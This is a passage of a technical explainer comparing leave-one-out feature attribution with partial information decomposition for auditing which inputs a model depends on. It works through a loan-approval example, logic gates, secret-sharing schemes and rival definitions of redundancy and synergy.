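# Can partial information decomposition find joint input dependencies that leave-one-out attribution misses?

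## What leave-one-out attribution and partial information decomposition measure

Feature attribution techniques measure which inputs a machine-learning model depends on, and how strongly. The simplest is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one input, keeps all the others, and records how much the result changes. Partial information decomposition (PID) comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty. It divides the information that several variables carry about another variable into information that any one of them supplies, information that only one of them supplies, and information available only from knowing them together. Both methods matter to auditors of AI systems because a model can depend on its inputs in combination as well as individually.

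Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor wants to know which of two fields the model relies on, the applicant's income or the size of the loan. To keep the arithmetic short, this example includes only these two fields and treats both as binary. Let X1 be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Let X2 be 1 for a small loan and 0 for a large one, so that 1 is the safer value in both. Let Y be the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

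### Three ways to leave an input out

Write f(x) for the model's output on an applicant x. The leave-one-out score of income for that applicant is

f(x) − f(x without income)

The auditor may track something other than the output, such as the loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) or an amount of information. Whichever quantity they track, they remove only income and keep every other field.

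"x without income" can be defined in several ways. Most models need a value for every input to make a prediction, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, so removing an input requires some convention. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes inputs, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it condenses the results into a score. Leave-one-out specifies only the third, and three forms of it are in common use.

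Masking overwrites the field without retraining the model. For example, the auditor replaces this applicant's income with the average income and reruns the model. For images, masking is called occlusion. The researcher slides a grey square across the picture and observes how the output changes. In permutation, a related method, the auditor shuffles incomes among applicants and measures how much the average loss rises.

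Retraining, known in statistics as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), means deleting the income column from the training data and fitting a new model with the same learning algorithm. The LOCO score is the new model's average loss minus the old model's, both measured on applicants neither model was trained on.

In ablation, the researcher leaves the application form unchanged and disables an internal part of the model, such as one neuron of a neural network, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many applicants. The score is again the resulting change in the model's output, but it now applies to that internal part rather than to a field on the form.

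Masking a field (occlusion) and retraining without it (LOCO) can give it very different scores, partly because they measure different things. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, note that occlusion describes the output of one trained model, while LOCO describes how well a type of model performs with and without the field. A field that changes the output a lot without making it more accurate gets a large occlusion score and a small LOCO score.

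The other reason is correlation between inputs. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out both scores for linear regression, taking the square root of the rise in squared error as the score. Their permutation score is the field's coefficient times √2 times the field's standard deviation; correlation with other fields does not enter except through that spread. Their LOCO score is roughly the coefficient times (1 − Δ), where Δ sets how strongly the inputs are mixed together. For two inputs that each have a coefficient of 1, the formulas give these values:

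- with no correlation, 1.41 for permutation and 1.00 for LOCO;
- with a correlation of 0.8, 1.58 and 0.67;
- with a correlation of 0.994, 1.90 and 0.14.

The permutation score rises slightly, only because the inputs vary more in this set-up. LOCO falls sharply because the retrained model can recover most of the removed input's information from the input correlated with it. Simulated regressions matched the formulas closely, and random forests (models that average many decision trees) followed the same trends less exactly.

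*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 10,000 observations in which two inputs, x1 and x2, were almost identical and unrelated to the target. The fitted linear model nonetheless contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancels on ordinary data. Shuffling x1 alone breaks the cancellation, so the loss rises and permutation ranks x1 as relevant, while LOCO correctly scores x1 as unnecessary for the task. The permutation result still reflects the model, which does contain x1, and the term would affect the prediction for an applicant with an unusual pair of values.

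So an auditor who wants to know how the lender's deployed model uses income should mask that input. Retraining without it shows whether the lender needed to ask for income. That is often useful to know, but it describes the data and the learning algorithm rather than the deployed model.

### What stands in for the missing input

An auditor who masks a feature must choose replacement values for it. These values form the background distribution, which may be a single fixed number or a population of values that the auditor averages over. Gevaert and Saeys list ten ways of removing a feature, including retraining. Most of the others differ only in their background distribution.

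Removal methods differ mainly in how they handle correlated fields. An interventional background draws the stand-in income from all applicants, whatever loan this applicant wants. An observational background draws it only from applicants who match this one in every remaining field. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that interventional removal gives credit only to inputs the model uses, whereas observational removal also gives some to inputs that merely correlate with them. If the lender's model uses income but not loan size, and high earners tend to ask for small loans, an observational score can still give loan size some credit.

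The observational choice also explains part of the gap between masking and retraining. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proves that, with squared error as the loss and the best possible predictor as the model, retraining without a field gives the same score as redrawing the field from matching applicants. In that setting, what matters is whether the replacement values preserve the field's relationships with the other fields, not whether the model is retrained.

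Researchers disagree about which background to prefer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports an experiment on loan data that supports the interventional one. It trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's fields by both methods, and changed the top-ranked fields. Changes guided by the interventional ranking cut the predicted risk of default far more than those guided by the other ranking. This is strong evidence about what the model computes, though the test measured success by the model's own predictions, which favours the method that looks only at the model. Critics object that interventional stand-ins create applicants who never occur, and that the model's behaviour on them can give strongly correlated fields implausibly large scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland. The interventional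 background is the better default for finding what a given model relies on, but an auditor who uses it should check how many of the applicants it creates could exist.

Attribution scores also depend on the reference population. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, an imaginary applicant in a German credit dataset. The model puts her chance of success at 0.73, just below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses her. The average over the whole dataset is 0.70. Measured against that average, Ruth's fields have on balance helped her, so the scores don't explain the refusal. Comparing her with people who passed fixes this. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by filling absent fields with the values of a passing reference when it computes the reasons a lender gives to a refused applicant.

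The same work shows that the auditor must also specify the scale on which to average. Suppose a model's log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) are 0 for half of the stand-ins and 4 for the other half. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, while averaging the probabilities gives 74%.

The standalone score is the opposite test. It starts with every field absent, supplies one, and records the change:

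f(income only) − f(nothing)

The retraining version, which Ewald and colleagues call leave-one-covariate-in, fits a model to income alone and compares it with the best constant guess. For an example without retraining, a model might rate an applicant by the larger of two marks, a function that Gevaert and Saeys use. This applicant has a mark of 1 for income and 2 for loan size. If missing marks are replaced with 0, removing the income mark leaves the output at 2, so its leave-one-out score is 0. Supplying only the income mark raises the output from 0 to 1, so its standalone score is 1. If missing marks are replaced with 1 instead, the output is already 1 when both are missing. Supplying the income mark doesn't change it, so the standalone score is 0 for the same model and applicant.

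### Dependence in bits

PID measures information in bits and builds on a few quantities from information theory. Suppose the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common and the model approves only high earners who want small loans.

| Income | Loan | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (X1 = 1) | Small (X2 = 1) | 1/4 | Approve |
| High (X1 = 1) | Large (X2 = 0) | 1/4 | Refuse |
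| Low (X1 = 0) | Small (X2 = 1) | 1/4 | Refuse |
| Low (X1 = 0) | Large (X2 = 0) | 1/4 | Refuse |

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about Y before learning anything else. Its formula is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Here the model approves a quarter of applicants, which gives 0.811 bits.

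Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the auditor learns that an applicant's income is low, refusal is certain and 0 bits of uncertainty remain. If the income is high, approval and refusal are equally likely and 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(Y;X1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. Loan size has a symmetrical role in the rule, so I(Y;X2) is also 0.311. The two fields together determine the decision, so I(Y;X1,X2) is the full 0.811. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas correlation can be zero even when they are dependent.

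Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that one variable adds about a target once another variable is known. Someone who knows the loan size still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and learning the income removes all of it, so I(Y;X1|X2) = 0.5. Income therefore gives more information about the decision when the loan size is known (0.5 bits) than when it is not (0.311 bits).

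Ewald and colleagues relate these quantities to the retraining scores for models that are optimal under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for models that output probabilities. In that case, a field's LOCO score equals its conditional mutual information with the target given all the other fields, and its leave-one-covariate-in score equals its mutual information with the target. If an optimal model were trained to predict the last column of the table, income would have a LOCO score of 0.5 bits and a leave-one-covariate-in score of 0.311 bits. Real models are not optimal, so in practice these equalities are approximate.

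### Four atoms and three equations

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced PID to fix a problem with an older measure, interaction information, which subtracts I(Y;X1) from I(Y;X1|X2). In the lending example, interaction information is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. It can also be negative, and negative values had no clear interpretation. Williams and Beer traced the problem to the measure's combining two different quantities. Information about Y that the variables share lowers the value, and information available only from the variables together raises it, so the result can be zero even when a system has plenty of both.

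Their scheme keeps the two apart. It distinguishes sources, here income and loan size, from a target, here the decision. It then splits the information that the sources carry about the target into parts, or atoms. With two sources there are four:

- redundancy, R: information about the target that either source supplies;
- unique information of income, U1: information that only income supplies;
- unique information of loan size, U2: information that only loan size supplies;
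- synergy, S: information that appears only when both are known.

Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that the auditor can compute from the table:

I(Y;X1) = R + U1

I(Y;X2) = R + U2

I(Y;X1,X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Each source on its own delivers the redundant information and its own unique part. The pair delivers everything.

These three equations have four unknowns. Conditional mutual information does not supply a fourth equation, because I(Y;X1|X2) is I(Y;X1,X2) minus I(Y;X2), and both terms already appear in the first three. In the lending example, the equations reduce to U1 = U2 = 0.311 − R and S = 0.189 + R. Any redundancy R between 0 and 0.311 bits satisfies them without making an atom negative, so the synergy S can be anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. The decomposition therefore needs a separate definition of one atom, and the other three then follow by subtraction.

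Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. For each outcome of the target, they compute how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome on average, keep the smallest of these amounts, and then average over outcomes. Approval has a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. All approved applicants have high incomes, and half of high earners are approved, so knowing the income of an approved applicant lowers the surprise to 1 bit. Income therefore provides 1 bit about approval. The same calculation gives only 0.082 bits about refusal, which is likely anyway. Loan size provides the same amounts, so the minimum for each outcome equals the amount from income, and the weighted average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. R is therefore 0.311 bits, both unique atoms are zero, and S is 0.5 bits.

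One objection to that answer is that income and loan size are independent in this population, so it is unclear in what sense they share anything. A definition under which independent sources share nothing would set R to 0, give each field 0.311 bits of unique information and leave 0.189 bits for synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to the problem and finds no consensus among them.

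In pure cases, the three equations and the rule that no atom may be negative determine every atom, so no choice is needed. These cases show most clearly what each atom means.

When one input copies another, the information they give about the decision is entirely redundant. Suppose half the applicants are high earners who all want small loans, the other half are low earners who all want large ones, and the model approves only the high earners. Income and loan size each determine the decision, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and so does the pair. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves U2 + S = 0, so U2 and S are both zero, and R must be 1. The result is the same whether the model's code uses income, loan size or both, because the records would be identical.

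For an example of pure unique information, suppose the two fields are independent again and the model approves all high earners and no one else, whatever the loan. Then I(Y;X1) is 1 bit and I(Y;X2) is 0. By the second equation, R and U2 are both 0, so U1 is 1 bit and synergy is 0. Williams and Beer give a more extreme example, in which the second source never varies.

Suppose a lender approves large loans to high earners and small loans to low earners. It refuses large loans to low earners as too risky, and small loans to high earners as not worth the paperwork. The model then approves exactly when one of X1 and X2 is 1 and the other is 0, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Half of high earners and half of low earners get their loan, so income alone carries no information about the decision. Neither does loan size alone, but together they determine it completely. The information is therefore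 purely synergistic, with R, U1 and U2 all zero and S equal to 1 bit. Liardi and colleagues compare synergy to posting an encrypted letter and its key in separate envelopes, so that someone who opens only one learns nothing about the message.

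## Which joint dependencies leave-one-out misses, worked through on logic gates

People often say that leave-one-out attribution is blind to inputs that matter only in combination. For two inputs this is wrong, and the PID equations make it easy to see why. Measured in bits, the leave-one-out score of income is its conditional mutual information with the decision, given the loan size. In terms of atoms, that is

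I(Y;X1|X2) = (R + U1 + U2 + S) − (R + U2) = U1 + S

The standalone score of income is

I(Y;X1) = U1 + R

So the leave-one-out score is unique information plus synergy, and the standalone score is unique information plus redundancy. This holds under every definition of redundancy that satisfies the three PID equations, because the redundancy term cancels in the leave-one-out subtraction.

Under the XOR rule all the information is synergy, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 1 bit, the maximum. Without the income field, for example, either decision is equally likely. Each input's standalone score is zero.

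Leave-one-out is easy to confuse with ranking features by their standalone scores, since both methods handle inputs one at a time. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes how many interpretable classifiers begin by ranking each feature by its own association with the target and discarding the weak ones. If a patient's risk depends on a combination of two biomarkers, neither predictive alone, this step discards both. Leave-one-out, by contrast, would reveal each biomarker's importance by removing it from a model that had both.

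Three of the lending rules already described are logic gates. In COPY, income and loan size always match, while AND approves only high earners who want small loans. Each input is equally likely to take either of its two values.

| Gate | Total information | Standalone score of each input | Leave-one-out score of each input | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | R = 1 |
| XOR | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | S = 1 |
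| AND | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits | R from 0 to 0.311, S = R + 0.189 |

Leave-one-out fails on the COPY gate. Either input alone is enough to produce the output, so removing one doesn't change it, and both inputs score zero although together they determine the output.

In the AND row, the equations do not fix R, so the score cannot show how each input's 0.5 bits divides between unique information and synergy. Adding the standalone score does not help, because the difference between the two scores gives only the interaction information, S − R, and leaves both S and R unknown. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) proposes its own measure of synergy but could only place its value for AND between 0.270 and 0.5 bits.

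The scores also don't show which inputs are paired. Suppose four independent fair coins determine a two-bit output, whose first bit is X1 XOR X2 and whose second is X3 XOR X4. Every input has a leave-one-out score of 1 bit and a standalone score of 0. Every score stays the same if the pairs are changed so that the output bits are X1 XOR X3 and X2 XOR X4.

PID's labels can identify an input's partners. Williams and Beer write {12} for the synergy of inputs 1 and 2, and {12}{34} for information available from either pair. The natural decomposition of the first output has one bit in {12} and one in {34}. Their own redundancy measure instead puts one bit in {12}{34}, as if the two pairs supplied the same bit, and the other in the four-way synergy {1234}. This is a known fault of the measure, which compares how much information each group supplies about an outcome without checking whether it is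 the same information. Whether the labels identify the right partners therefore depends on how redundancy is defined.

### Inputs that can stand in for one another

Redundancy and synergy can also occur together, and then leave-one-out does miss a joint dependency. Griffith and Koch give an example that takes XOR and supplies the first input again as X3. X2 keeps its leave-one-out score of 1 bit, while X1 and X3 drop to zero because either can replace the other. An auditor who relied on these scores would conclude that the output depends only on X2, even though X2 by itself carries no information about the output.

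Now suppose the second input is also supplied twice, so that Y = A XOR B, X1 and X2 are both copies of A, and X3 and X4 are both copies of B. In the lending example, the form might ask for income on both a payslip line and a tax line, and for the loan as both a total and a monthly repayment. Removing any one field leaves its copy in place, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero. No field on its own gives any information about the decision, so all four standalone scores are zero too. Yet the four inputs together determine Y completely.

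Each zero is correct, because the lender could drop any one of the four fields without making its predictions worse, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the lender could drop all four. *Disentangled Feature Importance* argues that retraining scores suit feature selection, where shared information counts as redundancy, and that attributing a prediction to the inputs that carry it is a different task.

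The missing bit is in the atom {13}{14}{23}{24}, which is the information available from any one of these four pairs of inputs but from no single input. Both sets of zeros follow from this label. With any number of inputs, an input's leave-one-out score is the sum of the atoms in which every group includes that input, because that information is unavailable without it. Its standalone score is the sum of the atoms in which the input forms a group by itself. Input 1 is absent from {23} and {24}, and every other input is also absent from two of the pairs, so this atom adds nothing to any leave-one-out score. It adds nothing to any standalone score because none of its groups has a single member.

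That the bit belongs in this atom follows from the axioms Williams and Beer set for any measure of redundancy:

- the order of the sources makes no difference;
- adding a source to the list never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains everything that one already listed does;
- the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.

Each of the four pairs determines Y. By the second axiom, adding Y itself to the list of pairs cannot increase the redundancy. Since every pair already contains Y, the longer list shares what Y shares with itself, which is 1 bit. So the four pairs share the whole bit. Any list that includes a group unable to determine Y, such as {1} or {12}, shares at most the information that group has about Y, which is zero. The bit therefore first appears at the list of the smallest sufficient groups. This holds for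 any measure that obeys the axioms.

Liardi and colleagues note that several later proposals reject the rule that more sources cannot mean more redundancy. One of these, *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral, 2020), defines the information that two inputs share as what someone would learn from the statement "the first input has this value, or the second has that one". For plain XOR with both inputs at 1, that statement leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which has the right output. It therefore lowers the probability of the right output from 1/2 to 1/3, which makes the redundancy negative, at −0.585 bits. The equations then give each input 0.585 bits of unique information and leave 0.415 bits of synergy. The leave-one-out score is still 0.585 + 0.415 = 1 bit, because the definition of redundancy affects only how the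 information is divided among the atoms.

All these scores are in bits, so they describe what an ideal retrained model would lose. Masking inputs to a deployed model can give different results. With two copies of each input, masking must detect some effect. A form whose two income fields disagree is one change away from both a low earner's form and a high earner's. Those two forms get opposite decisions, so whatever the model decides on the contradictory form, it differs from one of them. With three copies of each input and a model that takes a majority vote among them, masking fails as well, because changing one copy never changes the vote.

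### Secret sharing

Doubled XOR is a simple case of secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that distributes a secret among several people so that only authorised groups can reconstruct it. In a perfect scheme, unauthorised groups learn nothing. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, shows that the lists of smallest authorised groups correspond one to one with the PID atoms. Under the Williams and Beer axioms, a perfect scheme has all its information in the atom that matches its list. Cryptographers have shown how to build a perfect scheme for any such list, so every atom has an example in which it is the only nonzero atom.

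In these systems, removing an input destroys the whole secret if that input belongs to every authorised group, and otherwise destroys none of it. With three inputs there are 18 atoms. In eight of them no input belongs to every group, so all the leave-one-out scores are zero. Standalone scores detect seven of these eight, because each of the seven contains a group with one member. The eighth is {12}{13}{23}, where any two of the three inputs suffice to recover the secret.

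Rauh's first example is a scheme of this kind. Let S be the secret bit and let Y1, Y2 and Y3 be three more fair coins, all independent. The three shares are:

- A = (Y1, Y2 XOR S)
- B = (Y2, Y3 XOR S)
- C = (Y3, Y1 XOR S)

Someone who holds A and B can use Y2 from B to decode the second half of A and recover S. The other two pairs work the same way. A single share contains only bits that look random.

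Any two of the three shares are statistically independent, yet together they determine the third. An auditor who checked the inputs for correlated pairs would find none and might reasonably conclude that leave-one-out was safe to use. Real datasets are unlikely to contain a dependence this tidy, but the example shows that pairwise correlation is not a reliable warning sign in general.

### One decision at a time

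Leave-one-out can also fail for a single case even when the inputs are independent. Suppose the lender uses the AND rule and refuses an applicant with a low income who wants a large loan, which is the input (0,0). Raising the income alone or reducing the loan alone doesn't change the refusal, but doing both turns it into an approval. Both leave-one-out scores are zero for this applicant because each field is a sufficient reason to refuse.

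The 0.5 bits in the gate table conceal this, because they are an average. For one applicant, the leave-one-out score of income in bits is

log2 [ p(decision | income and loan) / p(decision | loan) ]

The score is 0 for applicants who want a large loan, because they are refused whatever their income. It is 1 for applicants who want a small loan, because their income decides whether they get it. Half the applicants are in each group, so the average score is 0.5.

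An averaged PID has the same limitation. It gives one set of atoms for the whole population, which doesn't show whether this applicant had one sufficient reason for refusal or two. Pointwise PID is an attempt to decompose each case separately. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) starts from pointwise mutual information, log2 [p(t|s)/p(t)], which measures how much an input value s raises the probability of the observed outcome t. The lender refuses three quarters of applicants and all low earners, so a low income supplies log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits about this refusal. The large loan supplies the same amount, and so do the two together.

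Pointwise information is awkward to divide up because it can be negative, so Finn and Lizier write it as the difference of two non-negative quantities, specificity minus ambiguity. Specificity is how surprising the input value is, and ambiguity is how surprising it remains once the outcome is known. Half of all applicants have low incomes, so the specificity is 1 bit. Two thirds of refused applicants have low incomes, so the ambiguity is log2(3/2) = 0.585 bits. The redundant part of each quantity is the smaller of the two inputs' values. Here the two inputs have the same specificity and the same ambiguity, so the redundancy is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits, which is all of the pointwise information. Unique information and synergy are zero.

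The definition of Makkeh and colleagues gives the same answer by a different method. Learning only that "the income is low or the loan is large" makes a refusal certain, which provides 0.415 bits of information. The two definitions therefore agree that this refusal has two interchangeable grounds, although they disagree about XOR.

Averaging can also distort the atoms, as an example from Finn and Lizier shows. Suppose each applicant provides one of two references, chosen at random, and that reference settles the decision. For each applicant, one reference supplies 1 bit and the other supplies nothing, so the two seem to share no information. Yet several well-known averaged measures, including Williams and Beer's, give half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no unique information. The pointwise version gives half a bit of unique information for each reference.

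A drawback of Finn and Lizier's decomposition is that its atoms can be negative. In another of their examples, one input always equals the target and a second matches it three-quarters of the time. The second input gets −0.811 bits of unique information, which Finn and Lizier interpret as misinformation. That interpretation is coherent, but it would need some explanation in an audit report.

A bigger concern for auditors is that pointwise redundancy still describes the data rather than the model's behaviour. Suppose income and loan size always match, as in COPY, and the model's code uses only income. Both definitions report 1 bit of redundancy for every applicant, but changing the income alone would reverse the decision. For AND, the information and the model's behaviour agree because all four kinds of applicant occur. Where they don't all occur, the auditor has to change the inputs and run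 the model.

### Removing or adding inputs in groups

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for PID, because joint removal finds the same dependencies. Doubled XOR has six pairs of inputs. Removing X1 and X2 together destroys the whole bit, and so does removing X3 and X4. Removing any of the other four pairs leaves one copy of each input and loses no information. If we instead start with no inputs and add one pair, {12} and {34} supply nothing, while each of the other four pairs supplies the full bit. Those four pairs, {13}, {14}, {23} and {24}, form the label of the PID atom. For the applicant at (0,0), we also found the two reasons by changing both fields.

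The sceptic is right about all-or-nothing dependencies like these. The list of smallest sufficient groups includes everything the atom shows, and we can find the list without defining redundancy.

Joint dependencies are hard to search for because there are so many groups of inputs to test. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 groups of all sizes. How large a group an auditor must test depends on whether they add inputs or remove them. Adding inputs shows nothing until the group is sufficient to determine the output, and removing them shows nothing until every sufficient group has lost at least one member. If any k of n shares reveal a secret, the auditor must add k shares or remove n − k + 1. For the parity of ten inputs (XOR extended to ten), removing one input is enough, but adding works only with all ten. With three copies of each XOR input, adding takes two inputs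 and removing takes three. It therefore makes sense to search in both directions, but even that can take many tests. If any 10 of 19 shares suffice, an auditor who starts with the smallest groups will find nothing in the first 262,143, whether adding or removing.

PID does not avoid this count, because its equations require the information that every group of inputs carries about the target. For four inputs, that is 15 quantities, which PID then distributes among 166 atoms.

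PID can distinguish systems that joint removal, measured in bits, cannot. Two examples from Griffith and Koch show this. In the first, the output is a copy of two independent fair coin flips, X1 and X2. In the second, each input consists of a letter and a digit. The letter is the same in both inputs, the digits are independent, and the output is the shared letter along with the XOR of the two digits. In both systems, each input alone supplies 1 bit, the pair supplies 2 bits, and removing either input loses 1 bit. The two systems match on every group of inputs, but the first has two bits of unique information, while the second has one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

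Griffith and Koch's synergy measure distinguishes the two systems, giving 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Williams and Beer's original measure gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy for both, so it cannot tell them apart. A simpler test would be to compare the inputs with each other, which would reveal the difference because the second system's inputs share a letter. Partial information decomposition therefore has an advantage over joint removal, but only with a well-chosen measure, and in simple cases an auditor can get the same answer by other means.

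Krishnamoorthy's method is a practical version of the sceptic's approach. It scores each pair of features by its interaction information, S − R, and adds high-scoring pairs to the model even if neither feature looks useful alone. It would pick out the right pairs in doubled XOR, but it would give both of Griffith and Koch's systems a score of zero, since synergy and redundancy cancel in the second. It also considers only pairs, and its accuracy fell on datasets that needed larger combinations.

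### Functional Information Decomposition

Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information Decomposition*, avoid the choice of a redundancy measure by changing what they decompose. Instead of recorded data, they take the complete rule from inputs to output and give every possible combination of inputs equal weight. That makes the inputs independent. They then count all of an input's standalone information as its independent contribution, and define total synergy as whatever is left of I(Y;X1,...,Xn) once those contributions are subtracted. An input's solo-synergy is the amount by which the total synergy falls when that input is removed. The loss from removing an input is then

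loss(Xi) = I(Y;Xi) + solo-synergy(Xi)

This loss is the leave-one-out score in bits. For AND it is 0.311 + 0.189 = 0.5, and for XOR it is 0 + 1 = 1. With two inputs, it is the earlier identity with R set to zero.

The result is a single answer for AND, where the PID equations allow a range, but it comes from a convention. Griffith and Koch's measure gives AND at least 0.270 bits of synergy, which implies at least 0.081 bits of redundancy between two independent inputs. Bohm and colleagues' framework has no redundancy term, so it cannot represent or test for such redundancy.

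Leave-one-out scores should not be added together, because their sum can exceed the information that the inputs carry jointly. Bohm and colleagues apply the method to Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. Each neighbour has a loss of about 0.383 bits and the centre cell has a loss of 0.110 bits. These losses add up to about 3.17 bits, but the nine cells together carry only 0.846 bits about the next state. Removing any one member of a synergistic group destroys the group's information, so the sum counts that information once for each member.

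Under the conditions that Bohm and colleagues impose, at least one averaged leave-one-out score is positive whenever the output depends on the inputs. If two combinations of inputs give different outputs, then changing one combination into the other, one input at a time, must change the output at some step. The input changed at that step has a positive score, because the combinations before and after the step both occur. The averaged score can therefore fail completely, as in COPY or doubled XOR, only if some combinations never occur.

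Leave-one-out scores can be small even when the inputs together determine the output. In a majority vote of 101 independent fair coins, one coin affects the outcome only when the other 100 split evenly, so each coin's score is about 0.08 bits.

Real data rarely cover every combination of inputs, and Bohm and colleagues treat the gaps differently depending on their cause. When a combination is possible but unrecorded, their method tries the possible completions and reports a range for the synergy. For example, if the records contain (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but never (1,1), the rule could be OR or XOR, and the synergy could be anywhere from 0.189 to 1 bit. An audit that relies on records alone can therefore leave a rule's synergy uncertain.

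Other combinations are impossible. An animal shelter that records dog, cat and other as three yes-or-no fields, plus sex, has 16 conceivable combinations, but only 6 can occur. Bohm and colleagues advise merging such fields into one, animal type, before the analysis. They add that the analyst cannot tell from the data which missing combinations are impossible, and has to know this beforehand. In doubled XOR, merging the two copies of A and the two copies of B restores plain XOR, and leave-one-out then gives each merged input a loss of 1 bit. This works only because the analyst had already spotted the duplicates, which leave-one-out had missed. Merging does not help with Rauh's three shares. Any two shares determine the third, so all three would have to become one input, which leaves no joint dependency to find.

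## Rival definitions of synergy and the proofs that none has every desired property

A list of the smallest sufficient groups shows which inputs work together. PID also gives each pattern an amount in bits, so an audit could report how much of a model's dependence is synergistic. Those amounts depend on the definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many. Several groups have proved that no definition can have all the properties people want.

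### Atoms for three sources

With three sources, the label of an atom is a collection of groups of sources, such as {1}{23}. No group in a label contains another, since anything you can learn from source 1 you can also learn from sources 1 and 2. The label {1}{23} refers to the information about the decision that source 1 supplies alone and that sources 2 and 3 also supply, but only together.

For example, suppose the lender applies the XOR rule to income (source 2) and loan size (source 3), and the form also records the decision of another lender that uses the same rule (source 1). The other lender's decision is enough to determine this lender's decision. Income and loan size are also enough together, but neither is enough alone, so the whole bit belongs in {1}{23}.

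Williams and Beer arrange the labels in a lattice, a diagram that places some labels below others. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains some group from the lower one. So {1}{2} is below {1}{23}, because {1} contains {1} and {23} contains {2}. By the same rule, {1}{23} is below {12}. Let R(α) be the redundancy of the groups in label α, meaning the information that every one of them supplies. It includes the atom at α and all the atoms below it, so

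atom(α) = R(α) − the sum of all atoms below α

The calculation, called Möbius inversion, starts at the bottom of the lattice with {1}{2}{3} and works upwards, subtracting from each label's redundancy the atoms below it. In the example with two lenders, {1} and {23} each determine the decision, so their redundancy is 1 bit. The labels below {1}{23} are {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2} and {1}{3}. Each includes a source that on its own carries no information about the decision, so under Williams and Beer's measure their redundancies and atoms are all zero. The atom for {1}{23} is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

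Mutual information supplies only seven equations for the eighteen atoms, so the definition of redundancy has to supply the rest.

### The same amount or the same information

Williams and Beer's definition, in symbols, is

R = Σ p(y) min_i I(Xi; Y=y)

where I(Xi; Y=y) is the average amount by which source i reduces the surprise of outcome y. The best-known objection to it concerns the first of Griffith and Koch's two systems, usually called the two-bit copy, whose target simply records two independent fair bits. The record has four equally likely values, and each source reduces the surprise of every value from 2 bits to 1. The minimum is therefore always 1 bit, and so is the redundancy, even though each source reports a different half of the record.

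According to Liardi and colleagues, Harder and colleagues objected that the measure compares the amount of information rather than its content. They proposed the identity property, which requires that when the target is a copy of two sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between those sources. A weaker version, independent identity, requires this only for independent sources, whose redundancy must then be zero.

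The objection is persuasive but not decisive. If someone renamed the four values A, B, C and D, nothing in the data would show that the target has two halves. Makkeh and colleagues' definition does take content into account, yet it also gives some redundancy here. Learning that "the first bit has this value, or the second has that one" rules out one of the four records and raises the probability of the right one from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth 0.415 bits. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, defend this result as the knowledge that two observers have in common when each sees one bit. Whether independent sources can share information therefore depends on how sharing is defined.

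### One AND gate, five synergy figures

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed another definition in 2014, starting from decision-making. Someone who will see either the income or the loan size, but never both, needs to know only how income goes with the decision and how loan size goes with it. On this view, unique information should depend on those two tables alone. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, restate the definition as

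U1 = min_Q I_Q(Y;X1|X2)

where Q ranges over every population that has the same two tables as the real one. The real population is one of the candidates, and its value of I(Y;X1|X2) is the leave-one-out score of income in bits. Unique information therefore cannot exceed the leave-one-out score, and the difference between them is synergy.

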